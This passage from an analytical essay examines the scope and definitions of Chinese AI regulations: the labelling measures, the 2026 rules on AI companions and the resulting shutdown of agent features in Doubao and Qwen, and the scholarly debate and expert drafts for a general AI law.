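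If a recruitment website uses a similar model to rank candidates for employers who log in, the recommendation provisions probably cover it, because it is a ranking algorithm that gives information to users. Under Article 17 of DigiChina's translation, the website would owe users an explanation if the algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests. It isn't clear that a rejected candidate counts as a user of a ranking made for employers. If two people lost a job because of the same software, the provisions might help only the one whose employer bought it as an online service.

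All three rules leave out a factory vision system that uses a model to check parts on an assembly line and reject the faulty ones, because it generates no content and gives no information to users of an internet service. They would still leave it out if the model controlled a robot arm that could injure somebody.

Other laws still apply to the systems that fall into these gaps, such as the Personal Information Protection Law when a bank or an employer handles people's data. But the three AI rules don't require the bank, the insurer or the factory to file their algorithms or assess their models.

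### The 2025 labelling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 2 applies them to online service providers that label AI-generated content under the three earlier rules, all of which it names. Article 3 describes this content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information made with "artificial intelligence technology", but the measures again don't define artificial intelligence.

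The two kinds of label come from the deep synthesis provisions. Article 4 requires a visible label in the circumstances listed in Article 17 of those provisions, so companies must still judge the risk of confusion themselves. It also explains where to put the label, such as at the start of a video or next to a chatbot's text. Article 5 makes the technical mark more specific by requiring providers to write certain details into the file's metadata, including their name or code and a number for the content.

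The labelling rule probably refers to the recommendation provisions because its Article 6 covers platforms that distribute content, whether or not they generate any. A platform must check each file's metadata and, if it finds an AI mark, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the platform must warn that it *may* be. If it finds neither but detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The recommendation provisions already required services to label unmarked synthetic content before passing it on, but did not set out these steps.

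The Shanghai company now has to check pictures in its app's feed that users made with a competitor's image generator. The measures can also affect output from systems that the three rules don't cover. If an employee of the insurer posts the internal chatbot's text on a public platform, Article 10 requires them to declare that the text is machine-generated.

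## Does the approach work? New rules and the argument over a general AI law, 2023 to 2026

### The case for separate definitions

By the autumn of 2025, a company running a public chatbot in China had to follow four sets of rules, none of which defined artificial intelligence. Sheehan still thinks other governments can learn from how the Chinese rules fit together, even if they reject the censorship in them. He gives practical reasons and is frank about the drawbacks.

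A separate rule can impose duties that fit a known concern. For example, the deep synthesis provisions require face-editing apps to include a consent prompt that would make no sense for a search engine. However, these duties can become outdated as technology changes. When ChatGPT came out, the deep synthesis definition still covered it, but many of the duties didn't suit it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, may cause similar trouble. All three definitions depend on the information or content a service gives people, but an agent can do its worst damage through its actions, such as deleting a customer's files. In spring 2026, TC260, the committee behind the safety standard for generative AI, published a 90-page report on agents. It describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out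 AI agent threats* (2026).

Regulators also learn from each rule. When CAC officials first met companies about their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary. But the CAC has learned mostly about online content, which it exists to control. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that it could keep leading once regulation reached driverless cars, finance or frontier research.

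Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, sees the same history as a strength. In an interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), he said that regulating social media, online games and e-commerce had given China a complete set of tools that it could reuse for AI. The evidence supports each view in a different area. The CAC's newest rule, on AI companions, borrows from China's limits on children's gaming. For research, however, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took the lead, and in April 2026 it and nine other bodies ordered universities, institutes and companies to set up committees to review the ethics of AI projects before they start.

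The algorithm registry is the best example of a reusable tool. Sheehan compares it to scaffolding because each new rule can require a filing without a new procedure. But he isn't sure the information in the filings is useful, and some companies had to file more than five times for one app. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said companies were still complaining about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

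Finally, the government can quickly fix a rule by issuing another. Sheehan admits that this can confuse companies, and says regulators accept the confusion in order to keep up. Each fix adds to the confusion, because the older rule stays in force and companies have to follow both.

### A test case: AI companions

The measures on AI companions show how this works in practice. The generative AI measures had called for preventing addiction but gave no details, and no enforcement followed. People in Chinese policy circles then took an interest in American lawsuits, especially one over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the app Character.ai. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft rule on "anthropomorphic" AI services.

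The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and "engage in emotional interaction with humans", in the translation used in Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026). They pointed out that this could describe nearly every public chatbot, since most sound human and will discuss feelings if a user brings them up. The draft did not define "emotional companionship services", but it gave them extra duties, which suggested that the main category was wider than companions. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, by contrast, gave only companionship and role-playing products as examples of what the draft covered.

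A lot of money depended on the answer. Under the existing standard, a company may train its models on users' conversations by default, as long as users can opt out in four clicks or fewer. The draft required each user's separate consent. In a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, asked how many people would agree if the request popped up when they opened the app. He expected AI companies to object together and the final text to change significantly. Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would put such a burden on all chatbots, because it would damage China's competitiveness.

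The CAC and four other bodies, including the planning agency and the market regulator, issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July.

| | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Service covered | Imitates human personality, thinking and communication, and interacts emotionally with people | Imitates the same traits to provide *continuous* emotional interaction |
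| Everyday tools | No express exclusion | Customer service, factual questions, work assistance, education and research excluded, unless they involve continuous emotional interaction |
| A user raises suicide or self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must take necessary steps to help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | One "minor mode" | Modes for different ages, parental consent under 14, and no virtual partners or relatives |

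The final definition is narrower, but the exclusions add less than they seem to. Concordia AI calls them explicit carve-outs, but the Chinese wording in 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) excludes these tools only when they involve no continuous emotional interaction. A maths tutor that also encourages a lonely child to confide in it every evening is therefore not excluded. The list helps by giving examples of ordinary products, but hard cases still depend on what counts as "continuous" and "emotional".

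"Continuous" could refer to one long conversation or to a relationship that lasts for weeks. It could also describe what a company designed its product to do or what a particular user does with it. Suppose a man uses a general chatbot for work and, after his divorce, starts talking to it about his feelings every night. His use is continuous and emotional, but the company didn't design the chatbot to be a companion. The measures don't cover the service if the test is how it was designed. If the test is how people actually use it, the company would have to monitor millions of ordinary conversations to find out when it had become a companion provider.

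### Two out of three

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, had proposed a way to settle part of this while the rule was still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan describe his proposal, an exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met at least two of three criteria:

1. The AI can recognise emotions, and this capability is switched on.
2. What it recognises affects its output.
3. It responds in a "structured empathetic style".

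The proposal regulates behaviour instead of a type of product. A general chatbot could fall outside the rule while it fixes a spreadsheet but come under it later if its behaviour changes, so the company could keep its ordinary service and apply the extra safeguards only when needed.

The criteria would be hard to apply, though. An airline's customer service bot that detects anger and apologises more warmly meets the first two, although few people would call it a companion. A language model also has no separate emotion detector that a company can switch off, because it picks up a user's mood from the text much as it picks up the topic. Every good chatbot might therefore meet the first criterion, or none might, depending on how an inspector tests for it. Hong wrote about the draft, so his criteria do not measure how long an interaction lasts. The word "continuous" in the final text would probably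 exclude the airline's bot, but a regulator would need another test to decide which interactions are continuous.

Singer and Sheehan expected a technical standard to handle much of this. By February 2026, TC260 had already called for submissions for one. They see a trend towards greater reliance on standards. The recommendation and deep synthesis provisions hardly needed them, the safety standard for generative AI came months after the measures it supports, and the labelling standard took effect on the same day as its rule. In their view, splitting the requirements between regulations and standards could produce precise rules that regulators can update easily, or it could combine vague regulations with overly detailed technical demands.

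A standard on emotional interaction would help decide whether a company has to comply with the rules, whereas earlier ones, such as the labelling standard, explain how to comply. Some Chinese standards are mandatory, including the one on labelling, and others are formally voluntary. In either case, if a committee's test decides in practice who has to follow a rule, the committee's work matters more than the wording of Article 2, and people who object to the rule's scope have to persuade the committee.

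### Doubao and Qwen withdraw custom agents

On 3 July 2026 ByteDance told users of its chatbot app Doubao that it would shut down the app's agent feature on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. The next day Alibaba announced that its Qwen app would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. In these apps, an "agent" was a chatbot with a name, a fixed personality and a way of speaking. Users could make companions and role-playing characters, but also tutors and office assistants (Wency Chen, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post, 2026).

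Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June. Users protested about losing their chat histories, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies withdrew tutors and assistants along with companions, although the measures exclude education and work tools that involve no continuous emotional interaction. A company that knew exactly where the boundary was could have kept its tutors and assistants, so the withdrawals are some evidence that the definition is too vague, but not proof.

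But a clearer definition might not have saved the feature, because complying could still have cost more than the feature earned. When users write the personalities, the company can't know in advance which agents will become companions, so it would have to keep checking every agent as conversations developed. It would also have to keep children away from any agent that acted as a girlfriend or a parent.

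The companies' explanations don't establish why they made the withdrawals. Doubao's notice cited only "product function adjustments". The dates make the new rule the most likely cause, and its uncertain scope probably made a complete shutdown more attractive than a partial one. But it is impossible to tell from the withdrawals how much of the decision was due to the definition and how much to the duties.

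### Why some scholars want a general law

The State Council first planned a general AI law in June 2023. In its annual plan of 11 May 2026, it called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress made a weaker commitment that day than setting a date for a first reading. It listed such legislation among the projects that others should research and draft, with a review to follow if circumstances allowed.

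Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), defends the delay. He told Legal Daily that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. In his view, rules for particular fields are more precise, and lawmakers can draw on court cases and local experiments when they write a general law later. He would wait until they understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how well existing regulation works. Two articles in state media made similar arguments in April 2026. One said conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, and the other said a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

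Zhi's conditions are sensible but hard to meet. If AI keeps changing quickly, lawmakers may never understand its development well enough to satisfy him. His own reforms also include moving algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority, which separate departmental rules can't do.

Copyright shows why a rule's legal rank matters. The generative AI measures prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. But Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, that a court can use the measures only as evidence of the care a company should take, not as a direct basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright. An illustrator suing a company for training on her pictures would therefore need to rely on the Copyright Law, which has no specific article on training generative models.

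The same Procuratorial Daily article criticizes the way each ministry regulates its own area, which can leave gaps. It doesn't call for a single law covering everything, and it reports an early consensus among scholars against trying to write a comprehensive law in one go.

### Four expert drafts

While the government worked, four groups of scholars wrote their own drafts, none of which has official force. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) cites a discouraging precedent. CASS scholars drafted a personal information law in 2005 after a government office asked them to work on the issue, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

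A CASS team led by Zhou Hui released the first draft of a general AI law in August 2023. It proposes a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before development or release. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the draft doesn't explain how officials would draw up the list, so its balance between safety and innovation would depend on what they included. The draft also places extra duties on "foundation models" without defining them. The permits would give a firm legal basis to something like the CAC's existing licensing of chatbots, but a company would still have to consult a separate list to learn whether it needed one.

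Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote the second draft. Like the CASS text, it is a comprehensive statute of about 30 pages.

The Nanjing University draft, published on 9 April 2026, is instead a 13-page "basic law" that sets principles and leaves the details to departmental rules and other instruments. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for three more statutes to accompany it, on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classifies others as high-risk, including uses in employment, finance and healthcare. It would therefore cover the bank's credit-scoring model, which the three existing rules do not cover. It also sets separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, which would help a travel agency that builds its chatbot on someone else's model.

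This draft would bring terms from the CAC's existing rules for internet services into a law for the whole economy. Its high-risk category includes systems with capabilities for "deep synthesis" or "social mobilization" that may cause systemic risk.

Zhejiang University's draft followed on 24 September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented its central theory, disagrees with Zhi about what is missing. Sun told Red Star News, in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), that China is moving from scattered to comprehensive legislation, and that the main obstacle is the lack of a principle to hold it together. His proposal is to compare three things:

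- what a system can do, in four levels from assisting a person to acting on its own
- how reliable its judgement is, also in four levels
- how much harm the task could cause, in three levels

Danger arises when a system is poorly suited to its task. A system that works well on routine medical scans may be a poor choice for a rare disease, and the answer is to use it for easier tasks rather than ban it. The draft presumes that tasks affecting life and health are high-impact, so it would probably cover the factory model that controls a robot arm.

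Sun's scheme addresses the source of the risk more directly than a list of technologies does, but it may bring back the paperwork that companies complain about. The draft requires an assessment for each version, use and setting, and another when the system or the task changes. Developers update models often, so one app could need more assessments than it has filings today. Sun acknowledges that someone still has to work out how to test a system's judgement and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

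### Where legislation stands

The government has become firmer about wanting a law. On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic" and "comprehensive" legislation. Caixin reported his remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no national AI statute. Three days later the legislature's Standing Committee closed a session at which it passed several laws and ratified an agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no general AI law among the results.

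Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The agency plans to have both separate rules and a general law, so the choice between them is less stark than it sounds in the debate.

Provinces are already writing their own AI legislation. In July 2026 Jiangsu's legislature reviewed a draft regulation to promote the AI industry. With no national law to follow, its drafters borrowed from Shanghai and Shenzhen and defined the industry as the one formed by making, using and integrating products based on AI technology, according to Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). This definition is enough to decide which companies to support, but it relies on the reader already knowing what AI is.

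Lawmakers are also using an ordinary statute to regulate AI according to how it is used. Xinhua reported that in August 2026 the Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Sheehan thought driverless cars were among the systems that might take regulation beyond the CAC's expertise. They can injure people without generating any content, and a traffic law can set rules for them without defining artificial intelligence.
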